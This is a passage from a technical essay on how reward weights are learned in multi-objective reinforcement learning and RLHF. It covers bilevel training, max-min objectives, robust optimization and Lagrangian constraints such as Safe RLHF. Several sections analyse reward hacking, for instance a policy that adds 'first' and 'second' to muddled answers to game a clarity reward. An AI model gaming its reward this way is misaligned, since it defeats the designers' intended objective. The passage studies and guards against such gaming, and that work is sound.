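Its derivative, J_i/σ³ + 1/σ, is positive for every σ, so training can always lower the objective by shrinking σ, and the weight 1/(2σ²) grows without limit. The term that was meant to restrain the weight now decreases as the weight grows. A signal expressed as a penalty, with a negative average, would still have a finite weight. Clamping σ would keep the weights of signals with positive averages finite, but they would all end up at the clamp.

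A designer could make the losses positive by defining each one as the shortfall from a perfect score, 1 − J_i. In the worked example at p = 0.5, the shortfalls are 0.7 for correctness and 0.4 for brevity. Weights of 1/L then give correctness 0.36 of the total weight, which favours the template. As the template share grows, the shortfall in brevity approaches zero, so its weight approaches infinity. If the weights keep pace with the policy, the policy moves toward solve only when its initial template share is below one sixth, compared with 2/7 for weights trained on J without any penalty.

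Measuring the shortfall from a higher ceiling doesn't help, because it only brings the weights closer to equal. The ceiling is also arbitrary, so the weights again depend on a scoring convention.

The probabilistic argument doesn't apply here either. In the original setting, a large σ means that a task's labels are noisy, which is a good reason to trust them less. But a low average for correctness usually means that the problems are hard. The checker may be perfectly accurate, and the designer may most want the policy to improve on those problems.

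## Training the weight against a different objective

Penalties and floors limit a weight that is still trained to increase the combined reward J. Two-level training instead uses J to train only the policy, and trains the weight to maximise a separate outer objective U, which depends on the policy's behaviour and contains no reward weights. Training then favours moving weight from correctness to brevity only if the policy trained with the new weights scores higher on U.

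Formally, the designer wants to

choose w to maximise U(θ*(w)), where θ*(w) maximises w₁J₁(θ) + … + w_K J_K(θ),

and θ stands for the policy's parameters. An exact solution would need a complete training run for every set of weights tried, so practical methods usually look only one policy update ahead.

### The gradient through the policy

With the basic policy-gradient method and a learning rate η, one update gives

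θ′ = θ + η(w₁∇J₁ + … + w_K∇J_K).

Differentiating the outer objective at the new policy with respect to one weight gives

∂U(θ′)/∂w_i = η ∇U(θ′) · ∇J_i(θ),

where the dot product is positive if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. A signal therefore gains weight when following it also raises U. The direct gradient, which causes the drift, is simply J_i, so there a signal gains weight by scoring highly.

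In the worked example at p = 0.5, the slopes of correctness and brevity with respect to the policy's logit are −0.15 and +0.20. If U is correctness alone, the outer gradient for a small step is proportional to (−0.15) × (−0.15) = 0.0225 for correctness and 0.20 × (−0.15) = −0.03 for brevity, so a rises. The direct gradient lowers a at the same point. Adding 0.5 to every correctness score would reverse the direct gradient but leave the outer one unchanged.

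| Outer objective | Solve earns | Template earns | The weight moves toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0.60 | 0 | correctness |
| 0.8 × correctness + 0.2 × brevity | 0.52 | 0.20 | correctness |
| Correctness + brevity, unweighted | 0.80 | 1.00 | brevity |

These directions hold at every p strictly between 0 and 1, so the threshold at p = 2/7 no longer applies. The outcome now depends on the choice of U.

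U must also stay fixed while the weights change. Suppose the designer used the current combined reward as the outer objective and had the software treat its weights as constants. The direct drift would disappear, but the weight would still move away from 4/7, rising from any start above it and falling from any start below. The same precaution applies to other training settings that gradients can tune in this way, which is called meta-gradient learning. For example, if training tuned the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, to raise the discounted return, and rewards were positive, the factor would rise toward 1. The 2018 work on learned intrinsic rewards avoids this problem by scoring the outer level on the task reward alone.

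### Learning when to use a shaping reward

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, apply two-level training to a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to make a task easier to learn. Their method, BiPaRS, keeps the true reward r at full strength and learns a weight z on the shaping reward f:

r′(S, A) = r(S, A) + z(S, A) f(S, A).

The weight can differ for every situation S and action A, and can be negative. The policy maximises r′, while the outer objective is the true reward r.

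They prove that the outer gradient is the average of ∇ ln π(A | S) × Q(S, A), where the gradient is with respect to the parameters of z, and Q is the true reward expected after taking A in S. The difficulty is that π depends on those parameters only through training. Hu and colleagues offer three approximations:

- Explicit mapping gives z to the policy as an extra input, so that the software can differentiate the policy's output with respect to z directly.
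- Meta-gradient learning differentiates through the latest policy update, as in the formula above.
- Incremental meta-gradient learning also carries forward the effects of earlier updates. It needs second derivatives, whose cost grows with the cube of the number of policy parameters unless the programmer approximates or drops them.

In each round, the algorithm first collects experience with the current policy, scores it with r′, and updates the policy. It then collects new experience with the updated policy, scores it with r alone, and updates z.

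The simplest test is cart-pole, in which an agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The true reward is −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise. A helpful shaping reward adds 0.1 for pushes that reduce the pole's tilt. When the agent could vary its force continuously, the two meta-gradient versions raised the average weight from 1 to 1.5 and 1.8. When the agent chose from a fixed set of pushes, plain PPO levelled off at about 170 steps, while every method that used the shaping reward came close to 200.

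Hu and colleagues then made the shaping reward harmful by giving −0.1 for pushes that reduced the tilt. Adding it at full strength kept performance low throughout. BiPaRS learned negative weights, which turned the penalty into a bonus. With continuous forces, explicit mapping reached about 130 steps and the other two versions about 180, close to what PPO achieved with no shaping reward. When they reused the learned weights to train a new policy, it learned faster and ended up better than the PPO policy.

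These results are not strong evidence for the outer objective, because training the weight directly on the combined reward would also have moved it in the right direction in both tests. Direct training would have raised the weight on the helpful reward, which was never negative and averaged above zero, and pushed the weight on the harmful reward, which was never positive, below zero. A better test would give +0.1 for harmful pushes, so that a directly trained weight would rise even though the reward is harmful.

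Two other experiments are more informative. In one, the shaping rewards were random numbers between −1 and 1. A direct gradient would give each weight the same sign as its shaping reward, making every bonus positive whether or not the action helped. BiPaRS outperformed the other shaping methods, with explicit mapping reaching about 170 steps in the continuous version. The other used five simulated robots and a shaping reward for low torque, which can conflict with moving well. On the one-legged Hopper robot, the two meta-gradient versions first reduced torque, then increased it again, and finished far ahead of the baselines.

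A single learned weight did better than all three versions of BiPaRS when the shaping reward was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere. The single weight did worse when the shaping reward helped with the pole leaning right but hurt with the pole leaning left. Learning a weight for each situation is therefore worthwhile only if the signal's usefulness varies between situations.

### The unweighted sum as the outer objective

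BiPaRS needs a true reward. Lu and colleagues' method is for cases where the designer has stated no preference among the signals, so its outer objective is the unweighted sum J₁ + … + J_K.

Their derivation looks one update ahead. To first order, the gain in the sum is η(w₁I₁ + … + w_K I_K), where

I_i = ∇J_i · (∇J₁ + … + ∇J_K).

They call I_i the influence of signal i. It equals the squared length of the signal's own gradient plus its dot products with all the other gradients. Because the gain is linear in the weights, maximising it would put all the weight on one signal at every step. Lu and colleagues therefore subtract μ times a divergence based on entropy, which measures how far the new weights are from the previous ones. The best weights are then

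w_i ∝ w_i(previous) × exp(ηI_i/μ),

scaled to sum to one. This divergence differs from the penalty toward the designer's weights. It limits how far the weights move in one step, but nothing pulls them back to where they started, and after many steps each weight is proportional to its starting value times the exponential of its accumulated influence.

The proof that the ratio between two weights stays bounded requires the step sizes η/μ to have a finite sum. A decaying learning rate can provide this, but a constant one can't over an unlimited run. The bound can also be very loose. With three signals, gradients of length up to 1 and step sizes that sum to 5, it allows the initial ratio between two weights to grow by a factor of e³⁰, or about 10¹³.

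In the worked example, the influences are −0.12[p(1 − p)]² for correctness and +0.16[p(1 − p)]² for brevity. The weight on correctness therefore falls at every p between 0 and 1. The method removes the direct drift, but it assumes equal weighting, which favours the template.

The outcome can be worse than under joint training. Lu and colleagues recommend starting with equal weights, but from there the example always ends at the template. This happens even if the policy starts out using the template only 20% of the time, a case where a directly trained weight could have prevented it. From a = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the policy can still end at solve if the weight moves slowly enough. Let k be η/μ divided by the policy's learning rate. With very small steps, the run ends at solve only if k is below about 1.34. At k = 1, a settles near 0.70. This result is fragile because any later noise that brings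 back templates can only lower a.

The rule also depends on units. If the designer scores correctness out of ten, its influence becomes +31.2[p(1 − p)]² and brevity's becomes −4.16[p(1 − p)]², so the weight moves toward correctness instead. Adding a second measure of brevity pushes the weight toward brevity, because the unweighted sum then counts brevity twice.

A designer with preferences can put them into the outer objective and keep the rest of the method. With 0.8 on correctness and 0.2 on brevity in U, a run that starts at p = 0.5 with equal training weights recovers. At k = 1, the template share rises to about 0.53, then falls to zero as the weight a climbs to about 0.82. If a starts at 0.8, it settles at about 0.88.

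The learned weight of 0.82 is close to the designer's 0.8 only by coincidence. It depends only on which signal has been moving the policy in a useful direction, so it doesn't estimate the designer's priorities. Suppose the template has disappeared and the policy mixes the long solution with the concise one introduced earlier. The outer objective scores the long solution 0.52 and the concise one 0.62. The brevity signal now favors the better response and the correctness signal slightly favors the worse one, so the weight moves back toward brevity. Under the direct gradient, the weight a could have continued to 1 and removed the concise solution.

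### The experiments on language models

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with three rewards, each either 0 or 1. The accuracy reward depended on whether the answer was right, the conciseness reward on how the response's length compared with the average length of earlier responses, and the clarity reward on whether the response contained explicit steps, marked by words such as "first" and "second". The team compared learned weights with fixed ones under three training algorithms: GRPO, the basic policy-gradient method REINFORCE, and RLOO, a variant that compares each response with the others in its group.

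The weight on conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2, while the weight on accuracy grew throughout training. The direct gradient would not have done this, at least late in training, because clarity scored much higher than accuracy. A separate analysis in the paper suggests a reason. Training on accuracy alone and on clarity alone produced similar models, whereas training on conciseness alone produced a different one. Signals whose gradients agree add to each other's influence, so accuracy and clarity could together outweigh conciseness.

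The table gives accuracy, average length in tokens and clarity, each averaged over the Pareto front, which is the set of checkpoints that no other checkpoint matched or beat on all three measures. The last column comes from the same paper's other set of experiments, which used a constant learning rate and normal clipping (a limit on the size of policy updates). The weights in that column were fixed at 0.25 for accuracy and 0.375 for each of the other two signals.

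| Algorithm | Equal fixed weights | Learned weights | Fixed weights, other training settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.830 / 861 / 0.960 | 0.836 / 650 / 0.980 | 0.837 / 650 / 0.970 |
| REINFORCE | 0.760 / 1,336 / 0.850 | 0.802 / 1,202 / 0.868 | 0.778 / 676 / 0.985 |
| RLOO | 0.820 / 847 / 0.937 | 0.820 / 701 / 0.980 | 0.830 / 565 / 0.967 |

In the main comparison, learned weights matched or beat all three fixed settings on every measure under GRPO. Across the three algorithms, they reached the Pareto front about six steps sooner, out of roughly 70. But in the last column, fixed weights with different training settings did about as well under GRPO and produced much shorter, clearer answers under REINFORCE. Part of the apparent benefit may therefore come from how well the learning rate and clipping suited each method. The REINFORCE result in the last column may be better than a typical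 run, since Lu and colleagues ran that setting three times and reported the run that converged fastest. They also report that learned weights again gave the best overall trade-offs on other datasets and models when all methods used the same constant learning rate.

The gains were small for Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where shorter responses consistently meant lower accuracy. The worked example has the same kind of conflict. Computing a gradient for each signal also takes a lot of compute. Runs took about 24 hours on eight H200 processors, even though the method used gradients only from the network's middle layers.

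Lu and colleagues propose a second method for designers who do have preferences. It keeps the designer's weights fixed and multiplies the whole combined reward by 0.5 + 1.5 tanh(ΔHV). ΔHV is how much the latest checkpoint enlarges the hypervolume, which is the volume of score combinations that at least one checkpoint so far has matched or beaten. The multiplier rewards progress on the Pareto front without changing the balance between signals, so it can't cause drift.

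Under standard GRPO, it should do almost nothing, because GRPO cancels any common multiplier. The reported GRPO results differ from the baseline by up to 0.018 in accuracy and about 80 tokens in length, with gains in some settings and losses in others. Those differences probably show how much results vary from run to run. The learned weights' advantage over equal weights under GRPO was 211 tokens, which exceeds that variation, and 0.006 in accuracy, which is well within it.

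### Weights fitted to human preferences

Human comparisons offer an outer objective that doesn't require training the policy at all. A designer shows people pairs of responses, asks which they prefer, and fits the weights so that the combined reward predicts their choices. The usual Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that response A beats response B to

1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

Only differences between rewards enter this formula, so adding a constant to a signal doesn't change the predicted choices. The weights need to be free to grow, because their overall size determines how consistent those choices are. The designer can rescale them to sum to one afterwards.

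For example, suppose 80% of raters prefer a correct but long answer to a wrong but brief one. The fitted weights on correctness (w₁) and brevity (w₂) must then satisfy w₁ − w₂ = ln 4, or about 1.39. If 60% also prefer a wrong, brief answer to a wrong, long one, then w₂ = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. So w₁ is about 1.79, and correctness gets 0.82 of the total weight. The calculation doesn't use the current policy's average scores.

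A gating network can make these weights depend on the prompt, so that brevity counts for more in a quick factual question than in a proof. If the network trains on the combined reward, it puts all the weight on one signal for each prompt. If it trains on preference comparisons instead, with the signals frozen, training doesn't reward it for favouring a signal that scores highly. The designer should then freeze the network before policy training begins. If the comparisons also come from responses that the policy didn't produce, the process is close to uninfluenceable, meaning that the policy can barely affect the weights the network learns.

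The fitted weights reflect whatever the raters prefer. If raters prefer confident, well-formatted answers because they can't check the mathematics, the weights will move toward confidence and formatting. The policy may also later produce responses with combinations of reward scores that were rare in the comparisons, and the fitted weights may be badly wrong for those responses.

### Weights calibrated on trusted scores

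A small set of reliable scores can play the same role. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* uses trusted scores to set the weights on several expert models when choosing among finished responses. One model generates candidates, each expert gives every candidate a score s_i, and the system picks a candidate with probability proportional to

exp(ω₁s₁ + … + ω_m s_m − s₁).

The last term corrects for the first expert having generated the candidates. The weights ω can take any value, and calibration adjusts them by gradient ascent to raise the average trusted score of the chosen candidates. Because the weights directly determine which response is chosen, computing the gradient doesn't require looking ahead through policy training. The gradient for each expert's weight is the covariance between that expert's scores and the trusted scores among the candidates, so an expert gains weight by ranking good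 answers above bad ones, regardless of how high its scores are overall.

In one test, a vision-language model answered multiple-choice science questions with help from a second, artificial scorer whose accuracy the researchers controlled. They calibrated the weights on 200 questions and tested them on 4,041 others. When the scorer was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, calibration gave it a negative weight, so a high score from it counted against an answer. When the researchers required the weight to be non-negative, the system ignored the scorer instead.

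The other test combined four language models on grade-school mathematics, again with 200 calibration questions. When Gemma-3-1B generated the candidates, 43.7% of its answers were correct. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate raised this to 55.5% with equal weights and 62.8% with calibrated ones. The best of the simpler rules, which ranked candidates by one model's score or by a plain sum, reached 59.4%. When Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four, generated the candidates, all these methods scored about 84%, so calibration did not improve on equal weights.

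The paper gives an example of a weight with no finite optimum, in which one expert answers two questions. The expert's weight goes to infinity if it leans toward the right answer on both, and to minus infinity if it leans toward the wrong answer on both. The weight has a finite optimum when the expert is right on one and wrong on the other. Unconstrained reward weights also grow under joint training, but here each step of this growth improves the trusted score. Picking the top candidate outright gives the same benefit without an infinite weight.

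Training the weight on a trusted set can still mislead when the set is small. An expert that favors the correct answer on 98% of questions has about a 67% chance of doing so on all 20 questions in a calibration set, and its weight would then grow without limit. With 200 questions, the chance is below 2%.

### When the outer objective is the weak point

Two-level training still depends on how well the outer objective, U, is specified, because the policy can learn to exploit U if the weights encourage this. Lu and colleagues' clarity reward is easy to satisfy by adding "first" and "second" to a muddled solution, and their outer objective counts that reward as much as accuracy. A policy that did this would raise U, so the weights would move to encourage it. Checking the outer objective on new problems wouldn't expose the problem if the check scored clarity with the same word list.

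If the outer objective is reliable, the policy may be able to train on it directly. In the worked example, a designer who can write U = 0.8J₁ + 0.2J₂ can fix a at 0.8, and training then moves straight toward solve. Learning the weight would only make training less direct. Two-level training makes more sense if the true reward is too sparse for the policy to learn from quickly, as in cart-pole, or if people can judge a few hundred responses but not the millions that training produces. In the second case, the judged responses have to be representative of the rest.

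Even a perfect U may provide no gradient for training the weight. If the policy trains to completion at each setting, it always solves when a is above 4/7 and always uses the template when a is below. With correctness as the outer objective, U is 0.6 above 4/7 and 0 below, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. The zero slope is harmless above 4/7, where every weight produces the same policy. But a gradient method starting from equal weights would stay there, even though a slightly larger a would be better, so the designer would have to try other values.

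Looking one update ahead restores a slope while the policy is still mixed, but the slope contains the factor [p(1 − p)]² and so shrinks as the policy settles. At p = 0.98 it is about 160 times smaller than at p = 0.5, so a policy that has nearly converged on the template recovers slowly, if at all. A one-step gradient would also give little credit to a curiosity bonus that may lead the policy to something valuable only after hundreds of updates. The incremental version of BiPaRS tries to retain such long-term effects, but it requires much more computation.

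### Updating both levels together

Practical methods change the weights before the policy has finished adapting to the previous ones. *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization* (Ivanova and Ablin, 2023) shows that this can concentrate the weights on very few items, though it studies weights on training examples instead of reward signals. The model minimises a weighted sum of its losses on the training set, and the weights change to reduce its loss on a separate test set. An example gains weight when its gradient aligns with the gradient of the test loss, after an adjustment for the curvature of the training loss.

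They analyse two extremes. If the model learns much faster than the weights, the process follows the true two-level problem, but slowly. If the weights move much faster, they respond to a model that is almost frozen. When every example has the same curvature, the pull on each weight is then constant, and all the weight goes to the example with the strongest pull, or to several examples if they tie. In the general case, if the weights settle at all, the number above zero is typically no larger than the number of model parameters. The model then trains on those few examples and generalises poorly.

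Their main experiment used 8,000 images of handwritten digits, 90% of them with wrong labels. A good set of weights would pick out the 800 or so clean images. The learned weights did this when their learning rate was between 0.1 and 100 times the model's, although it took about 1,000 times as long at the lowest ratio as at the highest. Above that range, the weights became extremely sparse and accuracy fell. In the most extreme runs, a single image held all the weight, but accuracy didn't collapse, because the model had learned from many images before the weights concentrated.

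The limit based on parameter count does not constrain reward weights, since a language model has billions of parameters and perhaps three reward signals. The constant-pull result does apply. When the policy is nearly frozen, the influences in Lu and colleagues' rule barely change, so the signal with the largest influence gains on the others exponentially and the weight goes to a corner, though a good outer objective changes which corner it reaches. In the worked example with 0.8 and 0.2 in U, a frozen policy at p = 0.5 and η/μ = 0.1, a passes 0.93 after about 430 steps, and the combined reward then no longer favours the concise solution that U ranks highest.

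## Weights that move toward the worst signal, and constraint multipliers

Reversing the direction of the weight update removes the drift without a separate outer objective. The policy still changes to raise the combined reward J, but the weight now changes to lower it, so every gain in J has to come from the policy. In the worked example at p = 0.5, brevity has the higher average, so the weight on correctness rises instead of falling.

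### The max-min objective

J is a weighted average of the signals' scores, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. Minimising it over the weights puts all the weight on the signal with the lowest score. The policy then solves

maximise, over policies, the smallest of J₁, …, J_K.

In the worked example, correctness, 0.6(1 − p), falls as the template share p grows, while brevity, 0.2 + 0.8p, rises. The smaller of the two is therefore highest where they are equal, at p = 2/7, with both scores at 3/7, or about 0.43. The matching weight is 4/7, because at any other weight the policy would move toward one of the two responses. The same point is a saddle in joint training, but it is the solution when the weight moves toward the worst signal.

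The policy now gives the template 29% of the time and answers correctly 43% of the time, instead of the 60% it would reach by always solving. The objective does not include the designer's 0.8. The drop in accuracy depends on how much the signals conflict. If the policy can also write the concise solution introduced earlier, the max-min policy writes it 53% of the time and the long solution otherwise, and never gives the template. Both scores are then 0.57.

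The scoring changes that helped joint training now do harm. Adding 0.5 to every correctness score makes brevity the lower signal more often, which raises the template share from 29% to 64%. Scoring brevity as 0 or −1 makes it the lower signal for every mixture, so the policy always writes the template. A designer can make correctness the priority again by rescaling, since a policy that maximises the smaller of J₁ and 3J₂ always solves the problem, but the factor of 3 is another weight that someone has to choose.

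The objective fits better when the signals share a unit and the designer wants to treat them equally. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) tested it on a simulated four-road junction, with each road's waiting time as a separate signal. More cars came from the north and south, and the learned weights were 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. The worst road's return was −1,455, compared with −2,397 under a controller trained on the plain average. Turning off weight learning widened the gap between the roads again.

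### A softened minimum

The designer can penalise the weights for moving away from chosen values w⁰, as in joint training. With strength t, the minimising weights become

w_i ∝ w⁰_i exp(−J_i/t),

and the policy maximises

−t × ln(w⁰₁ exp(−J₁/t) + … + w⁰_K exp(−J_K/t)).

This is close to the lowest score when t is small and close to the average at the designer's weights when t is large. With w⁰ at 0.8 and 0.2, the template share falls from 29% at t = 0 to 21% at t = 0.1 and 5% at t = 0.3. Above about t = 0.36, the policy always solves. A pull toward equal weights instead raises the template share, to 49% at t = 1.

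A softened minimum of linear functions is concave, so in the worked example it has one peak in p, whereas joint training had two stable endpoints. Training may still have trouble settling at that peak.

### Why training circles the solution

Suppose training adjusts p and a directly, without logits or penalties. With learning rate η, each step is

p ← p − 1.4η(a − 4/7)

a ← a + 1.4η(p − 2/7).

From p = 0.5 and a = 0.8, the template share p falls and the weight on correctness a rises. When p reaches 2/7, a is well above 4/7, so p keeps falling. Correctness is now the higher score, so a starts to fall, but p only starts to rise once a drops below 4/7. By then p is below 2/7, so a keeps falling past 4/7.

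Each step is at right angles to the line from the current point to the solution, so the point moves slightly further from the solution. Each step multiplies the distance by √(1 + (1.4η)²), an increase of about 1% at η = 0.1, until p or a reaches the edge of its range. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) derives the same growth for any number of variables in a game of this form.

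With logits, equal learning rates and very small steps, the worked example cycles in a closed loop. The template share swings between about 10% and 64%, and correctness between 54% and 21%, so the quality of the final policy depends on when the run stops. Ramesh and colleagues trained task weights in this direction, and their weights jumped from one task to the next, which looks like an extreme form of this cycling.

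Averaging can help, because the average of all the steps approaches the solution even if the last step doesn't. But the average is awkward to use with a large network, because averaging the parameters of several checkpoints doesn't average their behaviour. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) rules out parameter averaging for large models. A designer could instead save many checkpoints and pick one at random for each prompt, but would have to store and run them all.

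A simpler correction is a penalty that pulls the weight a back toward w⁰, which turns the circle into an inward spiral if the steps are small enough. Li, Ju and Shroff instead use an optimistic update. The policy and the weight first take a provisional step, then return to the original point and take the real step using the gradients expected after the provisional one. In the worked example at η = 0.1, this shrinks the distance by about 1% per step. Li, Ju and Shroff prove that the last step converges if training can set every response's probability freely. For a policy limited by its network, they prove only that it ends up near the solution.

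### The right weights can give the wrong policy

Park and colleagues use a small example to show that finding the optimal weights isn't enough. An agent has three actions, which earn the following on two signals.

| Action | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Combined reward at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Second | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best policy takes the first action half the time and the second half the time, which averages 1.5 on both signals. But if the weights are fixed at the matching values of one half each, training doesn't favor this mix, because always taking the first action also gives a combined reward of 1.5. Always taking the first action averages 3 on one signal and 0 on the other, and that 0 is worse than the lowest score from always taking the third action.

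The same thing happens in the worked example. At a = 4/7, solve and template earn the same reward, so a second run with the weight fixed at that value could end at any p. A designer therefore can't find a weight with max-min training and then reuse it as a constant.

Park and colleagues solve this by adding an entropy bonus, here on the policy's action probabilities instead of the weights, so that each set of weights has a single best policy. The usual penalty on distance from a reference policy has the same effect. With an entropy bonus of strength α, each of the first two actions has probability 1/(2 + e^(−1/(2α))), which is 0.42 at α = 0.5 and 0.498 at α = 0.1.

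### An adversary that stays close to the designer's reward

Plain max-min training allows every possible set of weights, including some the designer would never choose. Restricting the range restores the priority on solving. If the minimising weight must stay between 0.6 and 0.9, the policy always solves the problem, and it always writes the concise solution when one is available. But if the range extends down to 0.5, the policy in the two-response example goes back to writing templates 29% of the time, because the range includes 4/7.

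Researchers have applied this idea to whole reward functions by letting an adversary choose the worst plausible one. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) trains a language model against an adversarially chosen reward model, because a reward model learned from limited data can be wrong about unfamiliar responses. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) use correlation to define which reward functions are plausible. The designer supplies a proxy reward, a reference policy and a number r. The adversary can choose any reward function that, on the reference policy's behaviour, has correlation r with the proxy and a fixed mean and spread.

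They solve the adversary's problem exactly. If P is the new policy's average proxy reward, on a scale where the reference policy has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the policy maximises

r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the reference policy. At r = 1 only the proxy matters, and at lower values the second term penalises any departure that the proxy score doesn't account for. If the true reward is one of the adversary's options and the new policy does nothing that the reference policy never does, this quantity is a lower bound on the true improvement, measured in standard deviations. The correlation doesn't constrain the reward for behaviour that the reference policy never shows, so the adversary can make that reward arbitrarily low.

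A second version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known signals and lets the adversary choose the weights. In a traffic simulation, for example, the proxy reward gives speed, acceleration and the gap between cars weights of 1, 1 and 0.1, while the true reward uses commuting time in place of speed. A designer can inspect the adversary's weights to see which signals would hurt the policy most if they mattered more than expected.

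Liu, Sun and Zheng compared both versions with ORPO, an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy but relies on a single proxy. They used five random seeds in each of five settings and chose the r that gave the best worst-case return in each: 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for pandemic policy, 0.9 for blood-glucose control, and 0.4 for both a tomato-watering game and language-model training. They didn't run the weighted-sum version on the glucose and language-model tasks, whose rewards have only one signal.

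The general version had the highest worst-case return, and its true reward was competitive with ORPO's. The worst-case result is less impressive because the method maximises worst-case return and was tested at the same r used in training. A better test drew 1,000 random sets of weights at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic settings. The general version had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. When the test used signals from the true reward that were missing from the proxy, the general version lost little, while the weighted-sum version got worse. The weighted-sum version, whose weights are visible, therefore protects mainly against wrong weights on the listed signals, and much less against a missing signal.

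The method's main drawback is that it requires choosing r, which nobody can measure without knowing the true reward. Setting r too low makes the policy overly cautious. Training also requires an additional network to estimate χ², and ORPO improved when that network was trained for longer, so better estimation may explain part of the gain. The computing time for the weighted-sum version grows with the cube of the number of signals, which is trivial for three signals but not for thousands.

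### Constraints

Designers often care about an auxiliary reward only up to a point. They may want answers that are correct and reasonably brief, with no benefit from making them even briefer. In that case they can maximise the main reward subject to a minimum b on the auxiliary one:

maximise J₁ subject to J₂ ≥ b.

The standard method introduces a Lagrange multiplier λ, a non-negative number that acts as a learned weight on the auxiliary reward. The policy maximises

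L = J₁ + λ(J₂ − b),

while λ changes to minimise it. The derivative of L with respect to λ is J₂ − b, so with learning rate η the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(b − J₂)).

The weight on brevity rises only while responses are too long, and falls once they are brief enough. If the policy meets the brevity requirement without any incentive, the weight goes to zero.

Suppose the minimum brevity b is 0.6. The policy reaches it when 0.2 + 0.8p = 0.6, which gives p = 0.5 and a correctness of 0.3. For the policy to stay there, L must have zero slope in p. The slope is −0.6 + 0.8λ, so λ = 0.75. Correctness has weight 1, so its share of the total weight is 1/1.75, or 4/7, the same as in the max-min solution. Any minimum strictly between 0.2 and 1 gives this share, because the policy mixes the two responses only at 4/7. The designer now sets the priority between correctness and brevity by choosing b instead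 of the weight.

| Minimum brevity | Template share | Correctness | Multiplier λ | Correctness if the concise solution is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The multiplier also measures how much correctness the policy loses as the required brevity rises. In the two-response example, each extra 0.1 of required brevity lowers correctness by 0.075, so λ is 0.75. When the concise solution is available, λ is only about 0.07 for the last three thresholds in the table. A designer can therefore treat a high multiplier as a sign that the policy is giving up main reward to meet the constraint.

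Constrained training improves on both joint and max-min training in that adding a constant to every brevity score has no effect if the designer adds it to the threshold too. But the constraint applies only to an average. When the minimum is 0.6, half the responses are templates that are never correct. With many prompts, the policy could meet the minimum by sacrificing correctness on the hardest ones.

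### Constraints in language-model training

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used multipliers to stop training from pushing a reward too far. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two rewards, one for overlap with a human reply and one for matching that reply's intent, such as asking a question. Raising either reward first improved and then lowered a separate quality score made up of other text statistics. The researchers called this turning point the proxy point and used it as the constraint threshold.

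Their best method required each reward to equal its threshold, while the main reward was for staying close to the original model. The multiplier can then be negative, which pushes a reward that overshoots its threshold back down. This method and one with minimum thresholds both beat ordinary training with fixed weights, averaged over five seeds. The comparison was reasonably fair, because they chose the fixed weights from ten runs and also used ten runs to find the thresholds. However, they used the same quality score to set the thresholds and judge the results, and no people rated the replies.

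*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to helpfulness and harm. Raters compared responses on each quality separately, and the researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harm judgements. They wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but that is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average cost instead. After three rounds of training Alpaca-7B, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human raters also found the final model more helpful.

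We can't attribute all of that drop to the multiplier, because later rounds also added new judgements and prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Dai and colleagues' comparison with fixed weights is more relevant. They tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100 on the cost. The extreme values improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even 1 and 2 did worse than the learned multiplier when GPT-4 judged the results. A finer search might have narrowed the gap. A changing weight may also help by responding to the policy at different stages of training, as Moskovitz and colleagues suggest for their own results.

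Later work mostly tries to strengthen the guarantee or simplify the training:

- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors that replace the limit on average cost. HC-RLHF requires the policy to be safe with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model frozen and makes the trade-off while it generates a response.
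- *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) uses a formula for the best policy at each multiplier, so only the multiplier needs training. In a test with two candidate responses per prompt, it maximised safety subject to a minimum average helpfulness. The estimated shortfall in helpfulness fell from 0.2394 to 0.0006 on the training data, and there was none on the test data.
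- *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also take images, and reports a better balance of helpfulness and safety than its baselines.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the policy violates the constraint. In the worked example, the policy would maximise J₁ − λ × max(0, b − J₂). With a minimum brevity of 0.6, every λ above 0.75 gives p = 0.5, so the designer only needs to choose a large enough λ. Training may jitter around that point because the objective's slope changes abruptly there. If λ is below 0.75, the policy always solves and violates the minimum.

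### When the worst signal or the threshold is wrong

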